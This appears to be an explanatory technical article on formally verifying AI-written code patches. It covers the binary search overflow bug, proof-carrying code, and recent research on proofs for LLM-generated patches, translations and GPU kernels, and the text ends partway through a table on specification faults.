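# Machine-checked correctness proofs for AI-written code patches

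## What it means to ship code with a proof

A machine-checked correctness proof is a mathematical argument about a program, written so explicitly that another program can check every step. It shows that the code meets a specification, a formal statement of what the code must do, on every input the specification covers. Researchers have known how to construct such proofs since the late 1960s, but the work is laborious, and for most of that time only small or critical programs were proved correct. AI may change this, since a system that writes a patch might also write the proof.

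A patch is a change to existing code, usually one that fixes a fault or adds a function. Someone who receives a patch from an AI system can read it or test it. They could also check a patch certificate, which would contain a specification, a proof that the patched code meets it, and the assumptions on which the proof rests. The receiver would run a checker on the certificate. If it passes, it no longer matters who or what wrote the patch, provided that the checker is sound and the specification describes the right behavior.

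One line of code is enough to show all of these parts.

### A one-line patch and its proof

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. Two variables, `lo` and `hi`, mark the ends of the part that remains, and the usual line for the middle is

`mid = (lo + hi) / 2`

Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that this line is wrong. He had written it himself for Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

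The trouble is the size of the numbers. A 32-bit signed integer holds values from −2^31 to 2^31 − 1, which is 2,147,483,647. Take an array of 2^31 − 1 elements. The search starts with `lo` = 0 and `hi` = 2^31 − 2, so the first midpoint is 2^30 − 1. If the value lies in the upper half, `lo` becomes 2^30, and the second pass has to compute

1,073,741,824 + 2,147,483,646 = 3,221,225,470

which does not fit. The sum wraps around by 2^32 to −1,073,741,826, and half of that is −536,870,913. Java throws an exception at the negative array index. In C the result is unpredictable. The repair that Bloch gives is

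`mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2`

With the same inputs the difference is 1,073,741,822, its half is 536,870,911, and `mid` comes out as 1,610,612,735, which is right.

That calculation covers one pair of inputs. To cover all of them, the specification needs a precondition (what the code may assume about its inputs) and a postcondition (what it must guarantee about its result):

- precondition: 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi
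- postcondition: lo ≤ mid ≤ hi

A tool then derives verification conditions from the code and the specification. These are logical formulas whose truth implies that the code meets the specification. Machine arithmetic agrees with ordinary arithmetic as long as every intermediate result fits in 32 bits, so the subtraction and the addition each need a condition. The division doesn't, because dividing a 32-bit number by 2 cannot overflow. The postcondition also needs a condition. Let M = 2^31 − 1 and d = hi − lo, and let ⌊d/2⌋ be half of d rounded down.

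| What must hold whenever 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ M | Why it does |
| --- | --- |
| The subtraction fits: −2^31 ≤ hi − lo ≤ M | Since lo ≤ hi, the difference is at least 0. Since lo ≥ 0, it is at most hi, and hi ≤ M. |
| The postcondition: lo ≤ lo + ⌊d/2⌋ ≤ hi | Since d ≥ 0, ⌊d/2⌋ lies between 0 and d. Adding lo throughout gives lo ≤ lo + ⌊d/2⌋ ≤ lo + d, and lo + d = hi. |
| The addition fits: −2^31 ≤ lo + ⌊d/2⌋ ≤ M | The sum lies between lo and hi, and both of those fit. |

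This completes the proof. Proving the old line correct would require lo + hi ≤ M, which is false for the numbers above, so no such proof exists under this precondition.

Without the precondition, the subtraction in the repaired line could overflow too, as it does when `lo` = −2^31 and `hi` = 2^31 − 1. The surrounding loop therefore has to guarantee 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi each time it reaches the line. It does, because `lo` starts at 0 and only moves up to `mid` + 1, and the loop stops once `lo` exceeds `hi`. A statement such as 0 ≤ lo that holds on every pass is a loop invariant, and proofs about loops depend on finding the right ones.

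The postcondition, however, is rather weak, because the line `mid = lo` also meets it. A search with that line would still return correct answers, but it would check the array one element at a time. Choosing a specification that rules out unwanted implementations is itself a hard problem.

Jon Bentley had already proved a version of binary search correct in his book *Programming Pearls*, and tested it, but it contained the same bug that Bloch later found. Bentley described the faulty line as setting m to the average of l and u, rounded down. His proof assumed mathematical integers, but with 32-bit integers the sum of l and u can overflow. Bloch's own article needed a similar correction. His first repair for C and C++ added two signed numbers, and the result is undefined under the C99 standard if the sum overflows. He changed the line in 2008 after a reader told him about the problem. He concluded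 that a program has to be tested even if it has been proved correct. That is sound advice, although a proof over 32-bit arithmetic, like the one in the table, would have exposed the Java fault before anyone ran the code.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Nobody needs to fill in the table by hand, because a program called an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can decide logical formulas automatically. To prove a formula, the solver negates it and searches for values that make the negation true. Any such values are a counterexample, and if the solver can rule out every value, the formula holds. The documentation of SBV, Levent Erkok's Haskell library for handing such problems to a solver, includes this example. For the old line, the solver returns `low` = `high` = 2,147,483,647, which gives a midpoint of −1. For the repaired line, it finds no overflow. It also proves that the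 result equals the midpoint computed in 64-bit arithmetic, where the sum fits, which is a stronger property than the postcondition above. Verifiers such as Dafny, Verus and SPARK use solvers in this way. The programmer writes code and annotations, the tool generates the verification conditions, and the solver tries to prove or refute them.

A proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle works from a proof that someone has written out. The author may be a person, a search program or a language model. The upper bound in the postcondition would look roughly like this:

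1. lo ≤ hi (precondition)
2. 0 ≤ hi − lo (subtract lo from both sides of line 1)
3. ⌊(hi − lo)/2⌋ ≤ hi − lo (line 2, with the lemma that ⌊d/2⌋ ≤ d whenever d ≥ 0)
4. lo + ⌊(hi − lo)/2⌋ ≤ hi (add lo to both sides of line 3)

The proof assistant's kernel accepts or rejects such a proof. It checks each line against the rule that the line cites, without doing any search.

Checking a proof can be fast even when finding one is hard. At every step of a search there are endlessly many things to try next, and no algorithm succeeds on all true formulas. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) observe in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that theorem provers grow large for this reason, because one can always add another feature to reach another class of theorems. A checker only reads through steps already chosen. The first system to attach proofs to machine code, described by Necula and Lee (1996) in *Safe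 Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, took 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof and 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds to check it. Its checker was about five pages of C. However, checking time grows with the length of the proof, and Necula and Lee warn that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program.

A small checker also leaves less to trust. The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what it appears to mean. When a solver outputs only a verdict, the trusted base includes the whole solver. When a kernel checks a written proof, we have to trust the kernel but not the program that found the proof. Kernels have had faults too, but they have far less code to inspect. Appel and colleagues tried to find out how small the trusted base could get. Their system checked that machine code for the Sparc processor never executes an illegal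 instruction or touches memory outside a given range, and its trusted base was under 2,700 lines. Of these, 1,865 belonged to the specification rather than the checker. They covered the logic, the arithmetic, the definition of safety and, in 1,005 lines, a description of what Sparc instructions do.

Appel and colleagues add the condition that the theorem statement must come from a trusted source, though the untrusted party may supply the proof. Otherwise an adversary could prove something irrelevant or vacuous, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. An AI system that writes the patch, the specification and the proof does not meet this condition until someone else has examined the specification.

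### Why tests cannot replace the proof

Suppose a fraction ε of all inputs triggers a bug, and a tester draws k inputs at random. Each draw misses the bug with probability 1 − ε, so all k tests pass with probability (1 − ε)^k. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate that this probability is 0.905 when ε = 0.0001 and k = 1,000, so a thousand random tests would miss the bug about nine times out of ten. Bringing the chance of a miss below 5% takes about 30,000 tests, or about 3 million if the bug is one hundred times rarer.

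The value of ε depends on how the tester draws inputs. If the tester draws pairs with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi evenly from the whole 32-bit range, about half of them overflow, so a handful of tests would expose the bug in the old midpoint line. But programmers test binary search as a whole, on arrays, and the overflow cannot occur on an array with fewer than 2^30 elements. For tests on such arrays ε was zero, so no number of them would have exposed the bug. Bloch notes that an array of a billion elements was inconceivable in the 1980s, when Bentley published his version.

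Chosen tests do better than random ones. Anyone who suspects an overflow will try `lo` = `hi` = 2^31 − 1 and find the bug at once. Amrollahi and colleagues grant that curated tests raise the effective ε for known kinds of bug, but object that unknown kinds remain. They point to HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks for language models. When other researchers enlarged its test suite, roughly a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed. Testing every input would show whether the code is correct, but the midpoint line alone has about 2^61 valid input pairs, and a machine trying a billion per second would need about 73 years.

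A quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM shows the same asymmetry. One failing input was enough to rule out each faulty version, but for the sixth version readers had to argue why it was correct. A proof is that argument, and it has no sampling error relative to its specification. Unlike a failing test, however, a failure to find a proof is poor evidence of a bug, because some correct programs will go unproved with the time and tools available.

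### Proof-carrying code

In 1996, Necula and Lee, then at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed delivering a proof along with a program to address a problem in operating systems. The core of an operating system, called the kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant), has unrestricted access to memory. Developers sometimes want to run application code inside it for speed. One example is the packet filter, a short routine that examines each incoming network packet and reports whether the application needs it. A faulty or malicious filter could corrupt the whole system.

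The usual defences slowed the filters down. An operating system could interpret the filter instruction by instruction, which made it about ten times slower than native code in Necula and Lee's measurements, or it could insert a check before every memory access. They proposed proof-carrying code, in which the burden of showing safety falls on the untrusted producer of the code. It works as follows:

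1. The consumer, here the operating system, publishes a safety policy. The policy comprises a procedure for deriving a verification condition from machine code, a set of axioms, and a precondition that states what the consumer guarantees when it calls the code.
2. The producer derives the verification condition for its program, proves it, and ships program and proof in one file.
3. The consumer derives the verification condition again from the code it received, and checks that the enclosed proof is a valid proof of exactly that formula.
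4. If the check succeeds, the code runs at full speed with no further checks.

Tampering is pointless because the consumer derives the verification condition itself in the third step. If someone alters the code, that condition will almost always change, and the old proof will no longer prove it. If an altered file still passes, the altered code also satisfies the policy. A digital signature gives no such guarantee, as Necula and Lee note, because it shows where code came from, not whether the code is safe.

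The policy for packet filters allowed reads from the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but writes only to the scratch area. All jumps had to go forward, which guaranteed termination, and certain registers were off limits. The axioms described 64-bit machine arithmetic with its wraparound, so these proofs did not share the flaw in Bentley's. Necula and Lee wrote four filters in assembly language, of 8 to 47 instructions, and shipped each with its proof in a file of 385 to 1,024 bytes. The filters ran faster than equivalents in every alternative they tried. Compared with the interpreted version, the filter with the second most elaborate check made up the time spent on checking after 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on their network.

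The postcondition in these experiments was "true", so the proofs did not constrain the result. One of the filters was supposed to accept TCP packets for a given port, but its proof would still have gone through if it had accepted the wrong packets or none. Necula and Lee proved only that their filters were harmless and left correctness to the programmer.

Most later work on proof-carrying code also kept to safety, because one safety policy covers every program a consumer receives, while a statement of correct behavior has to be written for each one. Safety proofs are also far easier to automate. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) advised researchers to take type checking as their model rather than earlier work on program correctness. A compiler for a type-safe language already has the information needed for a safety proof, and if it preserves that information down to machine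 code, it can produce the proof automatically. Java and .NET brought a limited form of the idea to ordinary computers. Their bytecode verifiers check untrusted code using type declarations in the code itself, which the textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code* counts as one extreme of the same approach.

The richer form did not get nearly as far. Necula and Lee identified loops as the main obstacle. Their four filters had none, and when they tried a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, they had to write the invariant by hand because their prover could not find it. The trusted base was another worry. Appel reports that in one commercial implementation, the program that derived verification conditions had 23,000 lines of C, any of which might contain a bug that led to a proof of the wrong formula. *Invited talk* (2004), a conference address on the future of proof-carrying code, described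 the field in its abstract as still very far from the promised benefits, and identified the hardest questions as which policies to enforce and how the producer is to come up with a proof.

### The idea returns for AI output

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, proposed proof-carrying code completions, in which the company that runs the large language model produces the proof and the programmer who asked for the code checks it. This suits their resources, since finding a proof takes much more computation than checking one, and the company has far more computing power than the programmer.

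Kamran and colleagues did not expect such users to write specifications, so they too settled for general safety properties. The user picks one from a list, for example that no file path may contain a pattern that leads out of its directory. All operations with side effects, such as opening or writing a file, go through a fixed interface, where each operation has preconditions that enforce the chosen property. The model must write Dafny code in which every call provably meets those preconditions. If verification fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five attempts in total.

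The new scheme was tested on one task, in which GPT-4 had to write a function that appends a file name to the path `/home/user/documents/`. When asked for Python, it joined the two strings, so a file name beginning with `../`, such as `../../etc/passwd`, would lead out of that directory. When asked for Dafny under the new scheme, it produced code that verified on the first attempt, using about 3,350 tokens at a cost of about 11 cents.

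GPT-4 gave its function a precondition that the file name contain no dangerous patterns. The proof relies on that precondition, and the function never inspects the name itself. The caller must therefore ensure that the name is safe. If the calling code is also in Dafny, its author must prove this, and the guarantee holds. If an unverified program passes in `../../etc/passwd`, the proof does not apply. Kamran and colleagues attached the interface's preconditions by hand. They also checked by hand that the new preconditions did not contradict one another, because a contradiction would have made the proof empty. This one task shows that the scheme can work, but gives little evidence of how often it would. Checking the proof also takes more computation than in 1996, because Dafny relies on a solver to settle the verification conditions again on the user's machine.

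Two proposals from 2026 extend the idea from programs to other AI outputs. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) applies it to AI agents' actions. The consumer sets a policy, the agent submits an action with a short cryptographic certificate, and the verifier checks the certificate without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all of its private data.

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, call their version proof-carrying output. A named authority, such as a regulator, publishes a predicate φ(x, y) over signed inputs x and an AI system's output y. The predicate must be decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether it holds. An output complies if φ(x, y) = 1, and the system delivers it with a proof of this in Rocq or in a logic for statements about time. Before anyone acts on the output, the responsible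 party commits the query, specification, output, proof, timestamp and checker version to an append-only ledger. An auditor can later establish what that party had checked, and when. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax computation, the conduct of autonomous vehicles and the transparency of recommendations.

A proof of this kind covers a single input and its output, so it is much easier to obtain than a proof about a patch, which has to cover every run of the patched code. Avni and colleagues exclude from their scope whether the specification is correct and whether the inputs are authentic, so a tax computation with a valid proof can still start from false figures.

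## What a patch can be asked to prove

Necula and Lee proved that their packet filters were harmless, and the proof for the midpoint repair showed that the result lies between `lo` and `hi`. A patch certificate could prove more than either. The table lists five kinds of claim, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No run-time errors | Crashes, overflows and bad memory accesses on any input | Whether the result is right |
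| One named fault is gone | That fault, on any input | Other faults, including new ones that the patch introduces |
| Behavior is unchanged elsewhere | Damage to inputs that the old code handled correctly | What happens on the inputs the patch was meant to change |
| Equivalence to the old program or to a simpler one | Any difference in the result | Faults that the other program has too |
| Full functional correctness | Any result that the specification forbids | Whether the specification is right, and whatever it does not mention |

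The order is only rough, because full correctness does not imply unchanged behavior. Suppose a search function's specification allows it to return any matching position in a list. When a value appears three times, the old version returned the first match and the patched version returns the last. Both versions are fully correct, but a caller that relied on getting the first match will break.

### Run-time errors and named faults

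Nobody has to write a new specification to prove that a patch causes no run-time errors, because this is a safety policy like those of proof-carrying code. In *Partial Contracts Suffice*, Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026) use ESBMC, a model checker for C, to look for out-of-bounds accesses, invalid pointers, division by zero, arithmetic overflow, memory leaks and undefined shifts. Two of the three conditions in the midpoint proof also concerned run-time errors, and the line `mid = 0` would meet both.

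To claim that a particular fault is gone, someone has to state what the fault was. Amrollahi and colleagues did this by writing Lean specifications for six bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems try to resolve real issues in Python projects. The faulty code had passed each project's own tests. The specifications are "bug-separating", meaning that the fixed code satisfies the specification and the old code violates it.

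One of the bugs was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A derangement of a list is a rearrangement in which no position keeps its original element. SymPy's `generate_derangements` goes through candidate rearrangements and filters out those that are not derangements. The specification for this filter, where `perm` is the list and `p` a candidate, amounts to:

for all `perm` and `p`, if filter(`perm`, `p`) is true, then `perm[i]` ≠ `p[i]` at every position i

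The faulty filter compared `p` with the sorted version of `perm` instead of `perm` itself. For the list [1, 0] there are two candidates:

| Candidate | Derangement of [1, 0]? | Old filter, comparing with [0, 1] | Fixed filter, comparing with [1, 0] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [1, 0] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [0, 1] | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |

The old filter gets both wrong. The first row is the counterexample that Amrollahi and colleagues use to disprove its correctness in Lean. Sorting an already sorted list changes nothing, so the two filters agree on it, and only a test with an unsorted list could have exposed the bug.

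The error in the second row does not violate the specification, which only restricts what the filter may accept. A filter that rejects everything would satisfy it too. Amrollahi and colleagues chose this deliberately, since each specification targets the one property that its bug broke. The other five are similarly narrow:

| Bug | What went wrong | What the specification requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
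| SymPy 11438 | The code classified x⁴ + y² = c as a sum of equal even powers | If the classifier accepts an equation, all its exponents are equal |
| scikit-learn 10986 | The code copied a row of coefficients c into both rows of a matrix | The rows are −c and c |
| scikit-learn 10687 | A model with one input feature returned a bare number for its coefficients | The result is a vector |
| astropy 14309 | A file path with the wrong extension could still pass as a FITS image file because of another argument | If there is a path, its extension alone decides |
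| astropy 14995 | Combining data that had no mask with data that had one caused a crash | The operation never fails |

Two of these, scikit-learn 10986 and astropy 14309, determine the result exactly for the inputs they cover. The others allow a much wider range of results. For example, a vector of zeros would satisfy scikit-learn 10687.

The specifications are short, with a median of 28 lines of Lean per bug, and they describe small Lean models of the functions rather than the Python code. Amrollahi and colleagues picked these six for clarity from about twenty attempts, and some of the others depended on assumptions that did not hold in the rest of the project. The case studies therefore show that a short formal statement can catch a bug that a project's tests missed, but they don't estimate how often it would.

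### Fixing the fault and nothing else

Patches often break something else. Charalambous and colleagues cite a finding by Yin and colleagues that between 14.8% and 24.4% of post-release fixes in major operating systems were themselves incorrect. Language models also break code that they are only supposed to tidy up. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) compares original and rewritten programs on generated inputs. All six models tested produced rewrites that behaved differently, although they were instructed to avoid unsafe changes.

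A certificate for a bug fix should therefore make two claims. Let B be the set of inputs on which the old code was wrong. Then for every input x that meets the precondition:

- if x is outside B, new(x) = old(x)
- if x is in B, new(x) meets the postcondition

For the midpoint repair, the precondition is 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ M, where M = 2^31 − 1, and B contains the pairs for which lo + hi > M. Outside B the sum does not overflow, so the old line returns ⌊(lo + hi)/2⌋. Let d = hi − lo. Then lo + hi = 2·lo + d, and

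⌊(lo + hi)/2⌋ = ⌊(2·lo + d)/2⌋ = lo + ⌊d/2⌋

because a whole number can move outside the rounding. The right-hand side is what the new line computes, and the earlier proof showed that its intermediate results fit in 32 bits. This proves that the old and new lines agree wherever lo + hi does not overflow. The same earlier proof covers the second claim, since it established lo ≤ mid ≤ hi for all pairs, including those in B.

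It is also worth checking that B isn't too large, since a patch may change anything inside B as long as the postcondition still holds. For a pair in B, the sum lies between 2^31 and 2^32 − 2. In Java it wraps around to a number between −2^31 and −2, and half of that is always negative, so the old line was wrong on every pair in B.

The two claims together are stronger than the postcondition alone. The line `mid = lo` meets the postcondition but fails the first claim, because for `lo` = 0 and `hi` = 2 it gives 0, while the old line returns 1. A patch could still return `lo` for pairs in B. To exclude that, the postcondition would have to require the exact midpoint.

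The first claim also depends on the precondition. With `lo` = −1 and `hi` = 0 there is no overflow, but Java rounds −1/2 towards zero, so the old line returns 0 and the new line returns −1. The same repair would therefore change some results in a function that averages arbitrary signed integers.

### Disagreements about what was wrong

B is easy to settle for the midpoint bug because nobody defends a negative array index, but it is harder for many other bugs. In the scikit-learn case with one feature, the documentation specified a vector, so the bare number was a fault. But a user who had already written code to handle the bare number would see the fix as a regression. Without the documentation, it would be hard to say who was right.

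The same question can arise when two languages have different conventions. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, examined C programs that a language model had translated into Rust. Two of the C programs allocate memory with `calloc`, which returns a null pointer if no memory is available. The Rust versions use `vec!`, which panics instead. Kim and colleagues count these translations as incorrect, but they concede that one may want to accept them, since `vec!` is the usual way to allocate memory in Rust and allocation rarely fails. A user who agrees could change the memory model so that allocation always succeeds, which would eliminate the counterexample.

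Charalambous and colleagues use a property φ to mark the behavior worth preserving, so B contains the inputs on which the old code violates φ. In their tool, φ consists of ESBMC's safety checks. If the old code returns a wrong number for some input without violating a safety check, that input is outside B, and the tool would report the fix as a difference.

One approach is to compare only what a caller can observe. For example, a function `shrink` is meant to reduce a box by a fixed margin, but the old version left the height unchanged, and the patch corrects this. One caller, `usable_width`, reads only the width, which is the same in both versions, so the patch is safe for that caller. This approach avoids deciding whether the old height was wrong, but the proof does not cover a second caller that reads the height.

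### Proving things about two versions at once

A claim such as new(x) = old(x) is about two programs, but most verifiers check one. The usual solution is a product program, which runs both versions on the same input and asserts that their results match. An ordinary verifier can then try to prove the assertion. This is a form of relational verification, which means proving how two programs relate. *SkillForge* (2026) takes this approach with a small Dafny wrapper that checks whether a generated function and a reference return the same output for every input that meets their shared precondition.

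Loops take more care. It is usually easier to run the two versions' loops side by side, one pass at a time, and find a coupling invariant that relates the variables of the two versions. If the product program instead ran one loop to completion before starting the other, the verifier would need an exact description of what each loop computes.

A proof can compare two complete binary searches, one with the old midpoint line and one with the new, on any array with fewer than 2^30 elements. The coupling invariant is that `lo` and `hi` have the same values in both searches. It holds at the start. `lo + hi` cannot overflow on an array this short, so both searches compute the same `mid` on each pass. They read the same element, compare it with the same target, and update `lo` or `hi` in the same way. The invariant therefore holds on the next pass, and the two searches return the same answer.

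The proof never assumed that the array was sorted, nor did it show that either search finds anything. Relational proofs are attractive for patches because the old program takes the place of a specification that nobody has written. But the old program may be wrong, and a patch may rearrange the code so much that the two versions' loops no longer line up.

Charalambous and colleagues list several earlier tools of this sort. RVT, for instance, treats a pair of called functions that it has already found equivalent as one unknown function, and Reve searches for coupling invariants automatically. Their own contribution is to let a language model simplify the old version:

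1. The model proposes a contract for the old function, with a precondition, a postcondition and a list of the memory locations that the function may change.
2. ESBMC checks that the old function obeys the contract. A wrong guess fails here.
3. In the comparison, the contract stands in for the old function. ESBMC runs the new function on the same input and checks that it agrees with every result that the contract allows.

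For `shrink`, the contract only has to say that the new width is the old width minus 2.

Charalambous and colleagues tested the comparison on EqBench-C, a collection of 272 pairs of C programs. Without contracts, their tool reached a verdict on 70 pairs. Of these verdicts, 56 matched the benchmark's labels, and the other 14 reported a difference between programs labelled equivalent. The tool never reported that two different programs were equivalent. The researchers also found nine pairs that the benchmark's makers had mislabelled.

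With contracts from any one of three language models, the tool decided 102 to 106 pairs but raised 38 to 40 false alarms. All the correct extra verdicts exposed real differences, so on this benchmark the contracts helped find regressions but added no confirmed proofs of equivalence. The guarantee also applies only to runs in which both versions finish, so the method won't detect an infinite loop introduced by a patch.

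### Translation validation

Compilers also rewrite programs and may introduce errors. Proving a compiler correct for all programs is hard, and the proof needs work whenever the compiler changes. In translation validation, a validator instead compares the program before and after each transformation and tries to prove that the transformation preserved its behavior. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) describes how Tristan and Leroy used this method in CompCert, a verified C compiler. They verified the validators for two optimizations, so they could leave the optimizations themselves unverified.

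This approach is even better suited to a language model that rewrites code, because nobody knows how to prove in advance that all of its output will be correct.

Validators usually prove refinement rather than equivalence. In C and in LLVM IR, the intermediate language of a widely used family of compilers, some operations have undefined behavior, and compilers take advantage of this when they optimize. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, say that a new function refines an old one if three things hold for every input:

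- If the old function triggers undefined behavior, the new one may do anything.
- If the old function returns "poison", a marker for an ill-defined value, the new one may return any value but must not trigger undefined behavior.
- If the old function returns a well-defined value, the new one must return the same value and must not trigger undefined behavior.

If nothing is undefined, refinement is the same as equivalence.

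Whether the midpoint repair is a refinement depends on the language. In C, signed overflow is undefined, so the old line has no defined result for any pair in B. The new line agrees with the old one everywhere else, so it refines the old line on every input that meets the precondition. Given 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, a C compiler could legally make the repair itself. In Java, the old line returns a definite but wrong number on B, so the same patch is not a refinement and someone has to specify B explicitly.

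Liao and colleagues built Trivet, in which a language model writes refinement proofs or counterexamples and Lean checks them. On 148 LLVM transformations, it proved all 74 valid ones correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Some of the proofs hold for integers of any width, or for any number of loop iterations. Alive2, a solver-based validator that LLVM developers already use, works with fixed widths and unrolls loops only up to a limit. But the transformations Trivet was tested on did not come from a language model.

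### Results on AI-written translations and GPU code

Kim and colleagues had a language model translate 519 C programs into Rust, then used their tool R2C2 to try to prove that each translation refines the original. R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM IR so that one definition of behavior covers both. One AI agent matches up the arguments, and another writes a refinement proof in Rocq. Rocq's kernel then checks the proof.

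C and Rust often store the same data differently. In one example, a function looks for duplicates by sorting a copy of its input and comparing neighbors. The C version keeps the copy in an array on the stack, and the Rust version keeps it in a `Vec`, which points to memory on the heap. The proof treats both as the same abstract list. Under its coupling invariant, when the C loop is at index i, the Rust loop is at the pair that starts at i − 1.

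R2C2 proved 486 of the 519 translations correct and failed on 7, which used features it does not support. It produced counterexamples for the remaining 26, but Kim and colleagues judged only 3 of them genuine. Two were the `calloc` cases. In the third, the C program stores a string's length in a 32-bit integer, so a length of 2^32 + 3 becomes 3 and the program processes three characters. The Rust program also shortens the length to 3 but then goes through the whole string, runs past the end of its array and panics.

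The other 23 counterexamples were false alarms. The C source had undefined behavior, mostly from signed overflow, but the compiler had replaced it with well-defined behavior before the code reached R2C2.

Two earlier tools did much worse on the same translations. VERT, which combines random tests with a bounded search, reported false counterexamples for 120 of the 486 translations that R2C2 proved correct. RustAssure gave no result for 298 of the 519 translations. Neither tool found a valid counterexample for the three incorrect translations.

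This is the strongest result so far for AI-written translations, but the programs were small, with 13.3 lines on average and 154 at most. The researchers also chose by hand which inputs each proof had to cover, for example only positive integers. In a larger test on a 312-line image compression library, R2C2 validated the functions that read and write image files, but took 12.6 and 7.0 hours.

Optimization is another natural use, since an optimized program is supposed to return the same results as a simpler one. Much of this work concerns GPU kernels, the routines that run on graphics processors and do most of the arithmetic in AI models. (They are unrelated to the operating system's kernel or the proof assistant's.) Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) describe their equivalence checker in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* as the first for such code. It never accepts a kernel that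 isn't equivalent to the original, and for a defined class of kernels it always finds a proof when the two are equivalent.

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compares a GPU kernel with a reference written in PyTorch, where a matrix multiplication takes one line instead of several hundred. Before the system receives any kernels, people use Lean to define what each GPU operation means. For each kernel, the system then requires a proof that no two threads conflict over the same memory and a proof that the kernel's output equals the reference's on every input.

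The weaker of the study's two main models, GLM 5.3, completed the proofs for 10 of 12 single-operation kernels in two GPU languages and for 9 in a third. Opus 5.5 completed all five of the more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues also made 42 faulty versions of kernels that had passed, each with a single change. LARK rejected all of them, so no faulty kernel received a certificate, which is what matters for safety. But a rejection doesn't prove that a kernel is wrong. 18 of the rejections relied on a language model's analysis, which elsewhere in the experiments incorrectly found a fault in a correct kernel three times.

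LARK accepted nine of ten kernels adapted from production software. In the tenth, one thread reads a memory cell while another may be writing to it. The program discards the value it read, so the result is right and no test would detect the conflict. LARK rejected the kernel because its rule forbids every such conflict. Nine of the ten kernels differed slightly in meaning from the production code, for example by using a 32-bit index instead of a 64-bit one, and the theorems apply to the adapted versions.

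A more serious limit is that LARK treats every number as exact. Hardware rounds, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. With exact numbers both equal 1, so a proof that ignores rounding would allow either to replace the other. Zhang and colleagues leave rounding to tests. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) uses proofs over floating-point values, under explicit assumptions, and reports faults in AI-written kernels that both ordinary tests and proofs over real numbers or integers miss.

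### What preconditions and postconditions express badly

Even a full functional specification usually describes only the state before a function runs and the state after it returns, which leaves out much of what people want from a patch.

Speed is the most obvious omission. The slow search with `mid = lo` can satisfy a complete specification of searching, and a GPU kernel can be equivalent to the PyTorch code it replaces but slower. Many postconditions also apply only if the function returns, so termination needs a separate proof.

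With concurrency, other threads can act while a function is running, so its final state may be right when nothing interferes and wrong in other runs. LARK therefore needed a separate proof about conflicts between threads. A crash can also interrupt a function partway through. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of a database log that adds a record and then updates an index in a second write. If the power fails between the two writes, the index is wrong, but the postcondition doesn't apply because the function never returned. To catch this, the specification must also cover the intermediate states.

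Side effects such as reading a file or sending a message don't appear in a return value. R2C2 handles them by defining a program's behavior as the sequence of its interactions with the outside world, followed by the result. Refinement then requires that the old program could have produced every sequence the new program can produce. This works well for file operations, but someone has to model each kind of interaction first.

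Some patches are not meant to change behavior in any way a specification could describe. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tried to construct specifications and proofs for 266 Python patches. For 22 of them, the attempt failed for this reason, and most of those patches only renamed or moved code. An equivalence proof would suit such a patch better, since it could show that the program still behaves the same way. It could not show that the patch had renamed or moved anything, because a program left unchanged is also equivalent to the original.

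## Turning an informal request into a formal specification

The postcondition for the midpoint repair was lo ≤ mid ≤ hi, and a function that always returns `lo` meets it. A verifier would accept this function because it checks code against the postcondition and isn't given the request for a midpoint.

No proof can show that a specification matches what the person wanted, because a proof relates formal statements to each other and an intention is not a formal statement. Someone could write the intention down as mid = lo + ⌊(hi − lo)/2⌋ and prove that lo ≤ mid ≤ hi is a weaker condition. That would be useful, but the new formula is also a specification, and someone still has to judge whether it is what the person wanted. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) concludes that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct.

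Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader would expect [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number. Another would expect [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number gone. Both readings are easy to formalize, and logic cannot determine which one was intended. People and tools can, however, look for evidence that a specification is wrong.

### Three faults

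Let ψ(i) be the precondition on an input i, and φ(i, o) the postcondition on the input and an output o. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) call a postcondition precise if, for each input, it accepts every output the person intended and rejects all others. A postcondition can reject intended outputs or accept unintended ones, and the precondition can also be wrong.

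| Fault | Definition | Example for the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too strong | φ rejects an intended output | lo < mid ≤ hi rejects 0 as the midpoint of 0 and 1 |
| Too weak | φ accepts an unintended output | lo ≤ mid ≤ hi accepts 0 as the midpoint of 0 and 2 |
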